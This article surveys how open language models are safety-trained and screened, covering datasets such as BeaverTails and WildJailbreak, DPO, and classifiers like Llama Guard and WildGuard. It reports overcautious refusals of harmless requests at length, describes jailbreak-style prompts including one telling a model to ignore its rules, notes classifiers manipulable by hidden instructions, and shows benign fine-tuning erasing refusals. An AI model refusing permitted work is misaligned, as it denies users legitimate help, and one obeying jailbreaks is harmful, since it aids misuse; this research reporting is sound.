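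The prompts came from the same categories that Meta had used in training, so the test probably favoured its models. Red-teaming, a less predictable test, involved more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, law and civil rights. Early on, a red-teamer could get an unsafe reply from the smallest model about every 33 minutes. After several rounds of red-teaming and fixes, it took more than two hours.

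### What more safety data does to harmless requests

Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of the model to see how much safety data it needed. Each version used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples and between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. The average safety score rose steadily with more safety data, while the average helpfulness score hardly changed.

The team counted needless refusals separately because averages can hide them. Needless refusals of ordinary prompts rose from one reply to eight (0.006% to 0.05%). The team also wrote 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, including a request for a recipe for the sweet known as Christmas crack. The refusal rate on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%. XSTest later found the same problem in the released model.

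The change is visible in the replies to one prompt, in which the user asked the model to play a woman who calls pineapple on pizza an abomination, and invited her out for a slice. The versions trained on up to half the safety data accepted the invitation. The version trained on all of it declined and objected to the word "abomination". That reply's helpfulness score was 0.04, down from 0.81 with half the data.

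At intermediate amounts of safety data, the model grew more cautious about a request for insults to use at a comedy roast. With 10% of the data, it wrote the insults and added a reminder not to hurt anyone. With 25%, it said it could not help, then supplied some milder jokes. With 50%, it only gave advice about humour. The user had asked for jokes about a willing target, though some people would still prefer the last reply.

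### A few hundred examples

Few open projects could afford 100,000 safety samples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that far fewer can make a large difference. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 of Alpaca's instructions. These examples were questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data, reworded as instructions, with replies from GPT-3.5 that were mostly refusals. They trained two sizes of LLaMA and one of Falcon and found similar patterns in all three.

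Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, between 2% and 5% of the training data, made the model substantially less harmful. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the data, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest. This exaggerated caution tended to grow with the number of examples, with no sharp limit at which it began. A small team is therefore much better off using a few hundred examples than a few thousand of the same kind. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the model was overcautious because the training data had too few harmless questions that looked dangerous.

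A model trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", was also more likely to obey a harmful instruction, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", than one trained on examples phrased as instructions. The model with no safety examples gave safe replies when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but wrote an argument for the same claim when instructed to. A developer who tests a model only with opinion questions could therefore badly misjudge how it will respond to instructions.

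The researchers also tested Guanaco, which Dettmers and colleagues had trained on OpenAssistant's conversations. It gave unsafe replies to 24 of the 50 malicious instructions, far fewer than the Alpaca-trained model. The volunteers' data therefore contained some useful examples of restraint, though the system prompt's request for polite answers may also have helped.

Guanaco's failures resemble those of OpenAssistant's own models. When asked where to buy a gun without a licence, Guanaco warned that this might be illegal but still suggested ways to do it. Learning to warn users had evidently not taught it when to refuse. It also wrote racist jokes and claimed that women must be oppressed.

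### BeaverTails and its two rankings

Developers who wanted more safety data in 2023 had few options. Anthropic had published its comparisons of assistant replies but warned against training assistants directly on this data, because even the preferred reply may be poor. Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT's chat model, which was trained partly on this data, often responded to malicious instructions by saying it did not understand the question.

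For *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University had Alpaca answer thousands of red-teaming questions several times each. More than 70 crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The larger release has about 334,000 safety labels, 362,000 helpfulness comparisons and 362,000 harmlessness comparisons. Its licence rules out commercial use.

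The crowdworkers judged each question and answer together, so a hateful question followed by a reply that calmly corrects it counts as safe, though a toxicity classifier that scored the question alone would flag it. The printer complaint would pass for the same reason. Crowdworkers agreed on 82% of the safety labels but on only about 61% of the harmlessness comparisons and 62% of the helpfulness comparisons.

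With two sets of rankings, developers can train a reward model, R, for helpfulness and a cost model, C, for harm. The assistant then learns to maximise

R − λC,

where training raises λ if the replies are too harmful and lowers it if they are safe enough. Suppose shoplifting tips have a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. If λ is 0.5, the tips score 1.5 and the refusal 1. If λ is 3, the tips score −1 and the refusal 3.5.

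Ji and colleagues compared this method with alternatives by having GPT-4 judge each trained model's replies against the original Alpaca's:

| How training measured harm | More helpful than Alpaca | More harmless than Alpaca |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate harmlessness rankings | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Highest score from 14 harm classifiers | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Average score from 14 harm classifiers | 69.4% | 59.1% |
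| One ranking for helpfulness and harmlessness combined | 65.1% | 68.6% |

Separate rankings did better on both measures. Using the highest of the classifiers' scores also beat using the average, which supports the objection to averaging over Sparrow's rules. The results come from a weak starting model and an automatic judge, so the exact percentages mean little for other assistants. In the paper's example, Alpaca was asked about stealing from a grocery store and gave a plan. After training, it replied that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences.

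### WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) directly addresses the gap that Bianchi and colleagues suspected. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions built WildJailbreak, a public collection of 262,000 requests and replies. It has four parts:

| Type of request | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 50,050 | 50,050 |
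| Disguised as, or written like, a jailbreak | 82,728 | 78,706 |

The direct harmless requests, like XSTest's questions, use alarming words or mention sensitive subjects innocently. The disguised harmless ones look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous. For example, one tells the model to ignore its existing rules and then asks why left-handed people might face discrimination at work. A model that learns to refuse everything that looks like a jailbreak will wrongly refuse this request.

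The researchers added samples from these parts to 300,000 general instructions and trained the smallest Llama 2 base model on the mixture. They had removed replies containing refusals from the general data, partly because some began with a refusal and then complied.

| Safety data added | Toxic output on ToxiGen | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
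| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.9% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Older public safety data | 56.8% | 67.7% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Only WildJailbreak's harmful requests | 1.8% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Only WildJailbreak's direct requests | 4.5% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| All four parts of WildJailbreak | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

In the third row, training only on harmful requests made the model almost impossible to trick, but also made it refuse more than half of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks. Adding harmless requests to the training data nearly eliminated these refusals and hardly weakened the protection. The older public data, which included Anthropic's comparisons, did little to reduce toxicity. The researchers thought this was because the preferred reply in a comparison may only be the better of two bad ones.

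The dramatic figures for disguised requests come from a test the team made the same way as its training data. On XSTest, the differences are small. Even the model without safety data refused 8.4% of the harmless questions, so the search for refusals probably missed some, or the automatic judge counted other replies as refusals. The 65.9% on ToxiGen is far above the 21% that Meta reported for the same base model. The teams may have run the test differently, or instruction tuning without refusals may have made the model more willing to continue hateful text.

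These results also qualify the advice to use only a few hundred safety examples. In another experiment, 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made a large difference, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general ones, to handle more than 95% of direct and disguised requests satisfactorily. A small number of refusals can teach a model to turn down an open request for a racist joke, but it needs many more examples to refuse a disguised one. Including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones keeps the larger dataset from making the model refuse harmless requests too.

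Most of this public data still came from OpenAI's models. GPT-4 wrote WildJailbreak's direct requests, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. Bianchi and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to write their refusals. Open developers could now inspect and edit the examples, but they were still partly copying OpenAI's standard for refusals.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Collecting comparisons was difficult for small teams, and so was training on them, because RLHF with PPO is complicated and needs a good reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents DPO, a method that trains an assistant directly on the comparisons.

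DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, to earn a high reward without drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. If π_ref(y) is the earlier model's probability of giving reply y to a prompt and r(y) is the reward, the best possible assistant gives the reply the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the next step, which is to solve this equation for the reward:

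r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The ordinary reward loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the assistant in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))),

where y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the other one. The reward model has disappeared. The change in the assistant's own probabilities does its job.

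In the printer complaint example, the preferred reply is "Try restarting the router" and the rejected one is "Fix it yourself, idiot". At the start of training, the assistant is identical to the earlier model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training then makes the civil reply four times as likely and the abusive one a quarter as likely, the term inside σ, with β = 0.5, is 0.5 × (log 4 + log 4), or 1.39. The estimated probability that a person prefers the civil reply rises from 50% to 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22.

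The loss would be just as low if the civil reply became half as likely and the abusive one fell to one thirty-second of its earlier probability, because DPO only has to make the civil reply more likely relative to the abusive one. The assistant would have learned to avoid the insult, but it would also be less likely to give the advice about the router, and the comparison doesn't indicate which replies should replace them. Developers therefore need to check what the assistant writes as well as the loss.

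DPO suited small teams because it works much like instruction tuning. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, RLHF uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which then helps train both the assistant and a value function, a model that predicts future reward. DPO needs no reward model or value function, and the assistant doesn't have to write new replies during training. DPO's inventors reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods while adjusting almost no settings. They left open whether it would generalise to unfamiliar prompts as well as training with a separate reward model.

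DPO also made public preference comparisons more useful. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses 10,000 of BeaverTails' examples in a version of DPO with several objectives, so that developers can balance helpfulness against harmlessness. But DPO has no standard of safety beyond the pairs it is given, so if voters prefer bomb-making steps to a refusal, as they did in OpenAssistant's survey, it will train the assistant to give the steps.

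### From forbidden subjects to written policies

Meta's templates set the form of a reply according to the category of the request. This approach is easy to train but crude, because a question about shoplifting might come from a thief or a shopkeeper. From 2024, OpenAI published several methods that give more weight to the content of the reply.

One method was rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks each draft against short statements, such as that it apologises briefly or judges the user. Training combines the results with an ordinary helpfulness reward. Ji and colleagues mention that OpenAI had already used rule-based reward models in training GPT-4. Developers can change the policy by editing the statements, as with Anthropic's written principles. The method resembles Sparrow's rules, but it can penalise a refusal that lectures the user.

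Deliberative alignment, from December 2024, trains a reasoning model to recall and apply the safety policy in the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers first give the model the relevant policy and have it reason about a request. Another model, also given the policy, selects the good examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the assistant on the reasoning and the reply, much as Meta did with its safety instructions. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that has access to the policy. OpenAI reported that this made its models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

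In August 2025 OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5. The model learns to be as helpful as it can within the limits of the policy, rather than only deciding whether to refuse. If a user asks how shops catch shoplifters, for example, it could explain cameras and security tags without saying how to defeat them. This is close to the "hostage negotiation" that Anthropic's researchers had wanted in 2022. OpenAI reported that replies were more helpful and failures were less severe, especially for information with both legitimate and harmful uses. But OpenAI tested its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the training without its data.

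Open models can also learn to reason before refusing. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) trains 15 open models, from Gemma with 2 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, to reflect on the safety of a request before they answer. It groups the models by size because earlier work suggested that larger models reason better. A small assistant on a home computer may therefore benefit less.

### What developers of open models disclose

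Open weights reveal little about how a developer taught a model to refuse. The 2024 WildJailbreak paper found that every frontier model's safety training data was closed, even when its weights were open. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said that it had used deliberative alignment but did not release the training examples.

OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is much easier to study because the institute published the data for each stage of training, including instruction tuning and DPO. The sources include WildJailbreak. If the model refuses to explain how to kill weeds, anyone can search its training data for similar refusals.

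The Swiss model Apertus also comes with its training data. Unlike Meta, its developers filtered toxic text out of the data for the base model. They later used a written charter based on Swiss values to judge replies on controversial subjects. This lets readers examine and criticize their choices, though readers in other countries may not share those values.

Chinese developers publish many of the most widely used open-weight models but generally release less of the data behind them. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the final stage of training its R1 model used a reward for harmlessness that covered the model's reasoning as well as its answer. DeepSeek did not release the comparisons behind that reward with the report.

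Independent tests can show only some of the effects of safety training. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety training blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks, but also shows a small Llama 3.2 model refusing a harmless XSTest question. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers 21 open-weight models on four English-language benchmarks. It cautions that Qwen and DeepSeek models may refuse differently in their native languages, so an operator with Chinese-speaking users can't rely on the English results. It adds that automatic judges consider words and their immediate context, but not the history that makes some of them hurtful.

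## Classifiers that screen conversations, 2023 to 2026

An operator can add a safety classifier to a model however the model was trained. In early 2023, the common classifiers were trained on comments from websites and social media. People mostly post opinions on social media, but they ask chatbots questions or give them instructions, and a politely worded instruction can still request vile content.

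### What users typed to Vicuna

Lin, Wang and colleagues tested these classifiers on real requests in *ToxicChat* (2023). They sampled the first messages that people sent to Vicuna's public demonstration between 30 March and 12 April 2023, and published 10,166 of them, nearly all in English. Four researchers labelled messages as toxic or not, using a definition from earlier work on offensive language in social media. In a trial with 720 messages, they counted a message as toxic if at least three of the four labelled it so, and 7.22% of messages met this threshold. For the full dataset, two people read each message and the group discussed disagreements. They labelled 7.10% of these messages as toxic.

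To save work, the team treated the 4,668 messages with very low Perspective scores (under about 0.04) as harmless and did not label them. They estimated from the trial that this would miss about one toxic message in 48.

The table shows the recall and precision of several classifiers. Recall is the share of toxic messages that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are toxic. The last two rows are for the same small language model, RoBERTa, trained on different data.

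| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Jailbreaks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective, at its recommended threshold of 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

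Perspective was nearly always right when it flagged a message, but it missed 97% of the toxic ones. HateBERT flagged so many messages that its precision was about the same as picking messages at random. Training on a mixture of six older datasets didn't help much either. The resulting model had a recall of 37.2% and caught only 5.1% of the jailbreaks. The best of the six was ConvAbuse, which also comes from conversations with chatbots.

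Researchers often combine precision, P, and recall, R, into one number, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Perspective has an F1 of about 5% here, and the model trained on ToxicChat has an F1 of 72%. Giving this model Vicuna's reply as well as the user's message made no significant difference.

### Different ways of counting

Two much larger collections give other figures for how much of what people write to chatbots is toxic. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published a million conversations from the Vicuna demonstration and Chatbot Arena in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023). For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected about a million by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations.

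| Dataset | What counts | Who decides | Toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | A user's first message | Researchers | 7.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A conversation with any flagged message, from either side | OpenAI's classifier | 5.4% |
| WildChat | A user's message | Detoxify or OpenAI's classifier | 10.5% |
| WildChat | A chatbot's reply | Detoxify or OpenAI's classifier | 6.6% |

Counting conversations instead of messages can greatly change the toxicity rate. An average conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M has two user messages and two replies. If each of the four had an independent 1.4% chance of being toxic, 5.5% of conversations would contain at least one toxic message. The actual gap is smaller because toxic messages tend to cluster in the same conversations. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's classifier on a sample of 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged 3.1% of the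 users' messages, compared with 6.1% in WildChat.

The same test flags 0.53% of the prompts in OpenAssistant's dataset. Its volunteers had therefore prepared their assistant for users who write toxic prompts much less often than WildChat's users do.

The choice of classifier matters about as much. Detoxify, with a low threshold of 0.1, flagged 8.1% of WildChat's user messages, and OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.1%. Both flagged only 3.7%, about a third of the messages that either one flagged. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so an operator who relies on one classifier will miss many toxic messages that another would catch. Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful conversations that OpenAI's classifier had not flagged.

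The rates also depend on what people wanted from the chatbots. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the toxic user messages that OpenAI's classifier found in WildChat. Someone who asks for an erotic story presumably wants one, so much of the resulting text is not toxic in the sense of being unwanted. WildChat required no account and has more creative writing than LMSYS-Chat-1M, according to *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for searching both. A few persistent users can also raise the rate. In WildChat, only 211 users sent one jailbreak for sexual content a total of 3,903 times.

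### How rarity multiplies false alarms

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 messages, of which 722 are toxic, close to ToxicChat's rate. If it blocks 80% of the toxic messages and only 5% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 578 toxic messages and 464 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 55%, meaning that nearly half the messages it blocks are harmless.

As with Perspective's scores, precision falls as toxic messages become rarer. On a service where only 50 in 10,000 messages are toxic, the same classifier's precision would be about 7%.

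### Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built it by instruction tuning the smallest Llama 2 model, chosen partly because it is cheaper to run. Its prompt contains a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. The probability of its first word serves as a score, so an operator can choose a stricter or looser threshold.

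In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply falls under Meta's criminal planning category. The other categories are violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. Shoplifting tips break these rules even when the assistant gives them politely. The printer complaint probably doesn't, because the hate category covers attacks on characteristics such as race or religion, and "useless idiot" is an ordinary insult.

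Meta trained the model to follow whatever list of categories it receives. For some unsafe examples, the team removed the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". The operator of a site for crime writers could therefore delete "criminal planning" from the list without retraining the model.

The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the classifier catches more. A perfect classifier scores 1.

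| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's classifier | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's test, users' messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test, assistants' replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's test | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Meta's test uses Meta's categories, which the other tools were not trained on, and Perspective has no category for illegal weapons. ToxicChat is a fairer comparison because none of the three tools had been trained on it. Llama Guard still came first there, but by a small margin and with a much lower score than on Meta's test. On OpenAI's test, Llama Guard scored 0.872 and overtook OpenAI's classifier once Llama Guard's prompt included two to four examples for each category.

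The scores for individual categories are less certain. Meta's dataset has only 89 user messages about self-harm, and the team set aside about a quarter of the data for testing, so the self-harm score is based on roughly 22 messages. Inan and colleagues also warned that because the classifier is itself a language model, a user might be able to manipulate it with instructions hidden in a message.

### WildGuard's three questions

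Llama Guard cannot detect when an assistant refuses too much. If someone asks how to kill a Python process and the assistant declines to discuss violence, the question and the reply are both safe, but the reply is useless. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore trained one model to detect harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals.

They trained it on about 87,000 examples, including jailbreaks and harmless requests that look dangerous. GPT-4 wrote or labelled many of these, so this open classifier partly reproduces the judgments of a closed model. The table shows F1 scores on the team's own human-labelled test of 1,725 requests and replies.

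| Classifier | Harmful requests | Harmful replies | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 88.9% | 75.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4 | 87.9% | 77.3% | 92.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.9% | 66.5% | 53.8% |
| Llama Guard | 56.0% | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 12.1% | 16.9% | 49.8% |

Only WildGuard and GPT-4 could report refusals. The team counted every reply that the others labelled safe as a refusal, which explains their low scores in the last column. A simple search for typical refusal phrases scored 66.3%. The test also follows WildGuard's definitions of harm, and the team generated most of it in the same way as the training data.

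WildGuard's lead is smaller on tests made by others. It averaged 86.1% on five public tests of harmful requests, compared with 84.6% for GPT-4 and 77.0% for Llama Guard 2. OpenAI's classifier scored highest on OpenAI's own test, and Llama Guard 2 scored lower than the original Llama Guard on ToxicChat.

People also find it difficult to judge whether a reply is harmful. The three annotators' agreement was 0.50 for harmful replies and 0.72 for refusals, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of a classifier's error on this task probably comes from disagreement about the right answer.

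About 2% of WildGuard's training examples (1,888) were messages from real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Training without them lowered its F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. Some of their benefit may come from their similarity to the test data, because ToxicChat and part of LMSYS-Chat-1M come from the same website.

Rao and colleagues also tested the classifiers as filters around Tulu 2, an open assistant, on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 harmless lookalikes from WildJailbreak. If a classifier flagged the request or the reply, the user got a refusal.

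| Protection | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Aegis Guard, strict version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Safety training on WildJailbreak | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Safety training and WildGuard | 0.7% | 1.7% |

On this test, a good filter was about as effective as safety training, and combining the two worked better than either alone. WildGuard had an advantage over the other filters because its training data included jailbreaks made with the same method as those in the test.

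### Reading the operator's own policy

Ordinary classifiers learn from labelled examples rather than written rules, so changing a rule means labelling new examples and training again. Llama Guard's list of categories reduced this need, and in October 2025 OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model available with 20 billion or 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the operator supplies a written policy along with the text to be classified, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict.

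The policy might be "Flag insults aimed at other people, but not insults aimed at the assistant." The printer complaint would then pass. If the operator later opens a forum where customers talk to one another, it could change that sentence to prohibit the same words there.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models with others, including Safety Reasoner, the tool OpenAI uses on its own products. In the first test, a model had to judge the same text under several policies and got credit only if it applied all of them correctly. The other columns are F1 scores.

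| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 test | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A model can score 46% and still be right about each policy most of the time. With five policies, for instance, a model that was right about each one 85% of the time would be right about all five only 44% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. The larger version was hardly better than the smaller one, and slightly worse on ToxicChat, so most operators have little reason to pay for it.

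OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model reading a policy. The model's written reasoning can also include statements that don't match the policy. When a user's message tried to make the smaller model say a phrase that its instructions prohibited, the model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss of that size. OpenAI ran this test with the model acting as a chatbot and does not discuss the risk for classification, where a user could try the same trick to get a verdict of "safe".

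Reasoning also takes time and computing power. For some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of total computing for safety reasoning. To reduce the load, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which messages the slower model checks. In the earlier example with 722 toxic messages, the slower model would check 1,042 messages instead of 10,000. It could clear most of the 464 false alarms, but it would never receive the 144 toxic messages that the fast classifier missed.

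### The comparison in 2026

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compares 13 safety classifiers and two general-purpose models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, carried out the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes four of the 13 classifiers. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently, and it published the prompts it used.

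Each model classified 7,232 user messages from WildGuard's test, ToxicChat and XSTest. The company concluded that no classifier is best overall. Some catch more unsafe messages but also block more safe ones, so an operator has to decide which error is worse for its service. A children's service may accept a rate of false alarms that would probably be too high for a tool for novelists.

The test included no assistants' replies, so it doesn't measure how well these classifiers catch an assistant that insults its user. The headline score also weights the three datasets equally, although ToxicChat has 5,083 messages and XSTest 450. Questions designed to look suspicious therefore count for far more than they would in real traffic. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard also depend partly on the policy Artificial Analysis wrote for it. That policy permits a steamy romance scene between adults, so a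 model that follows it will lose points wherever a dataset labels such requests as harmful.

Different models lead on other benchmarks. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 open models on 79,331 samples and reports the highest recall, 84%, for a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard, ahead of much larger models. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's own Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticises such benchmarks for using improvised lists of risks instead of established safety policies, which makes their results hard to compare.

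The study that favoured Qwen Guard treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. Prioritising recall is reasonable when screening for instructions on suicide, but generally a poor rule when screening for rudeness. If the hypothetical classifier were made stricter, so that it caught 95% of the 722 toxic messages and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, it would catch about 108 more toxic messages than before and block about 1,400 more harmless ones.

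Every check also adds a delay. A classifier can read the user's message while the assistant starts its reply, but to check the whole reply, the operator has to hold it back until it is finished. Small models can be fast. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reports that a family of open models, which mainly screen for attacks on AI agents, took 45 to 57 milliseconds per sample in the developers' own tests.

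Screening can also be cheap. OpenRouter's *nemotron 3.5 content safety* lists an NVIDIA classifier from June 2026 at $0.20 per million tokens. A user message and its reply in WildChat average about 740 tokens together, so checking a million such exchanges would cost roughly $150, plus the cost of processing the classifier's instructions and any earlier messages. A model that writes out its reasoning would cost more.

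### Languages and dialects

Almost half the exchanges in WildChat are not in English, but ToxicChat is over 99% English, and all the data Meta used to turn Llama 2 into Llama Guard was in English. Newer classifiers cover more languages. NVIDIA lists nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai, for a classifier based on Llama 3.1, and 12 for the model on OpenRouter. SingGuard's developers tested theirs in 133. Help Net Security reports that they also added a component to Llama Guard 3 that raised its F1 by 17.6 points on their multilingual test of user requests, though that test concerns attacks on agents rather than abuse.

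A list of supported languages doesn't show how many mistakes a classifier makes in each. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, argues that operators should test classifiers in the language and setting where they will use them. Dialects need the same testing. Artificial Analysis reports no separate results for African-American English or for messages that mention minorities, where older toxicity classifiers made many of their mistakes. Models that read a whole conversation are more likely to recognise friendly slang or a quoted slur, but a high average F1 is not evidence that they do.

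Artificial Analysis also does not report how often two classifiers agree on the same message. The low agreement in WildChat was between Detoxify and OpenAI's classifier in 2024, and newer models may agree more. An operator can check by running two newer classifiers on a few hundred of the service's own messages and reading the cases where they differ.

### Sharing classifiers through ROOST

OpenAI prepared gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source tools for online safety. ROOST helped identify what developers needed, tested the model and wrote documentation. It also started the ROOST Model Community, where people who use such models can share effective policies and test results. Small operators could benefit most, because few can afford to have thousands of examples labelled.

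ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the model as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. This is an advantage over Perspective, whose users must find a replacement by the end of 2026. ROOST also presents the release as a chance to study a moderation model that OpenAI's products use. This slightly overstates the connection, since OpenAI describes the released model as an open version of the same approach, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored higher on most of the tests.

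A downloaded classifier is permanent, but someone has to run it. The operator has to pay for the computing, write a policy, choose a threshold, and decide whether to check replies as well as requests and what to do with flagged messages. Someone who runs an uncensored model at home, or sells access to one because it refuses nothing, has no reason to do any of this.

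## What happens to safety training after an open model is released

Suppose a printer company downloads an open assistant and trains it further on 5,000 of its own support conversations. None of the customers asked for anything dangerous, so the data contains no refusals. The company wants the assistant to learn about its printers, but the training may also make it more willing to explain how to shoplift.

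This can happen because the assistant's knowledge of printers and its tendency to refuse depend on the same parameters. Further training adjusts whichever parameters make the replies in the new examples more likely. If a change also makes refusals less likely, nothing corrects it, because none of the new examples contains a refusal.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that the smallest Llama 2-Chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo became less safe after further training on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca's and Dolly's. Training on harmful examples made them more unsafe still. To test the models, the researchers gave them 330 harmful instructions covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5. They suggested that a model may forget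 its earlier safety training, or that data rewarding only helpfulness may pull it away from harmlessness. As an example of the risk, they described a chatbot for high school students whose developer trusts the original safety training and takes no further precautions.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on only 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by about 10%, so a developer who tested only the model's knowledge could easily miss the damage. Examples chosen at random did about as much harm as those whose updates conflicted most, or least, with the safety training, so removing a few examples would not have prevented it.

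To see what had changed, the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer:

margin = highest refusal logit − highest compliance logit.

Customisation can make a model refuse less often without weakening its tendency to refuse. Suppose that in response to a harmful request, "Sorry" has a logit of 6 and "Sure" has 4. If these were the only options, the margin of 2 would make the model refuse 88% of the time. If customisation raises "Sure" to 7 and leaves "Sorry" at 6, the margin falls to −1 and the model refuses only 27% of the time. Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in a real model. The refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up higher.

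If the refusal signal remains in the model, refusals should be easy to restore. A few safety examples brought them back, and starting each reply with a fixed refusal-like phrase cut compliance with harmful requests by 50% without any training. LoRA, which trains small additions to a model and was the basis for the Guanaco developers' method, also reduced the early damage, but it protected less as the amount of new data grew.

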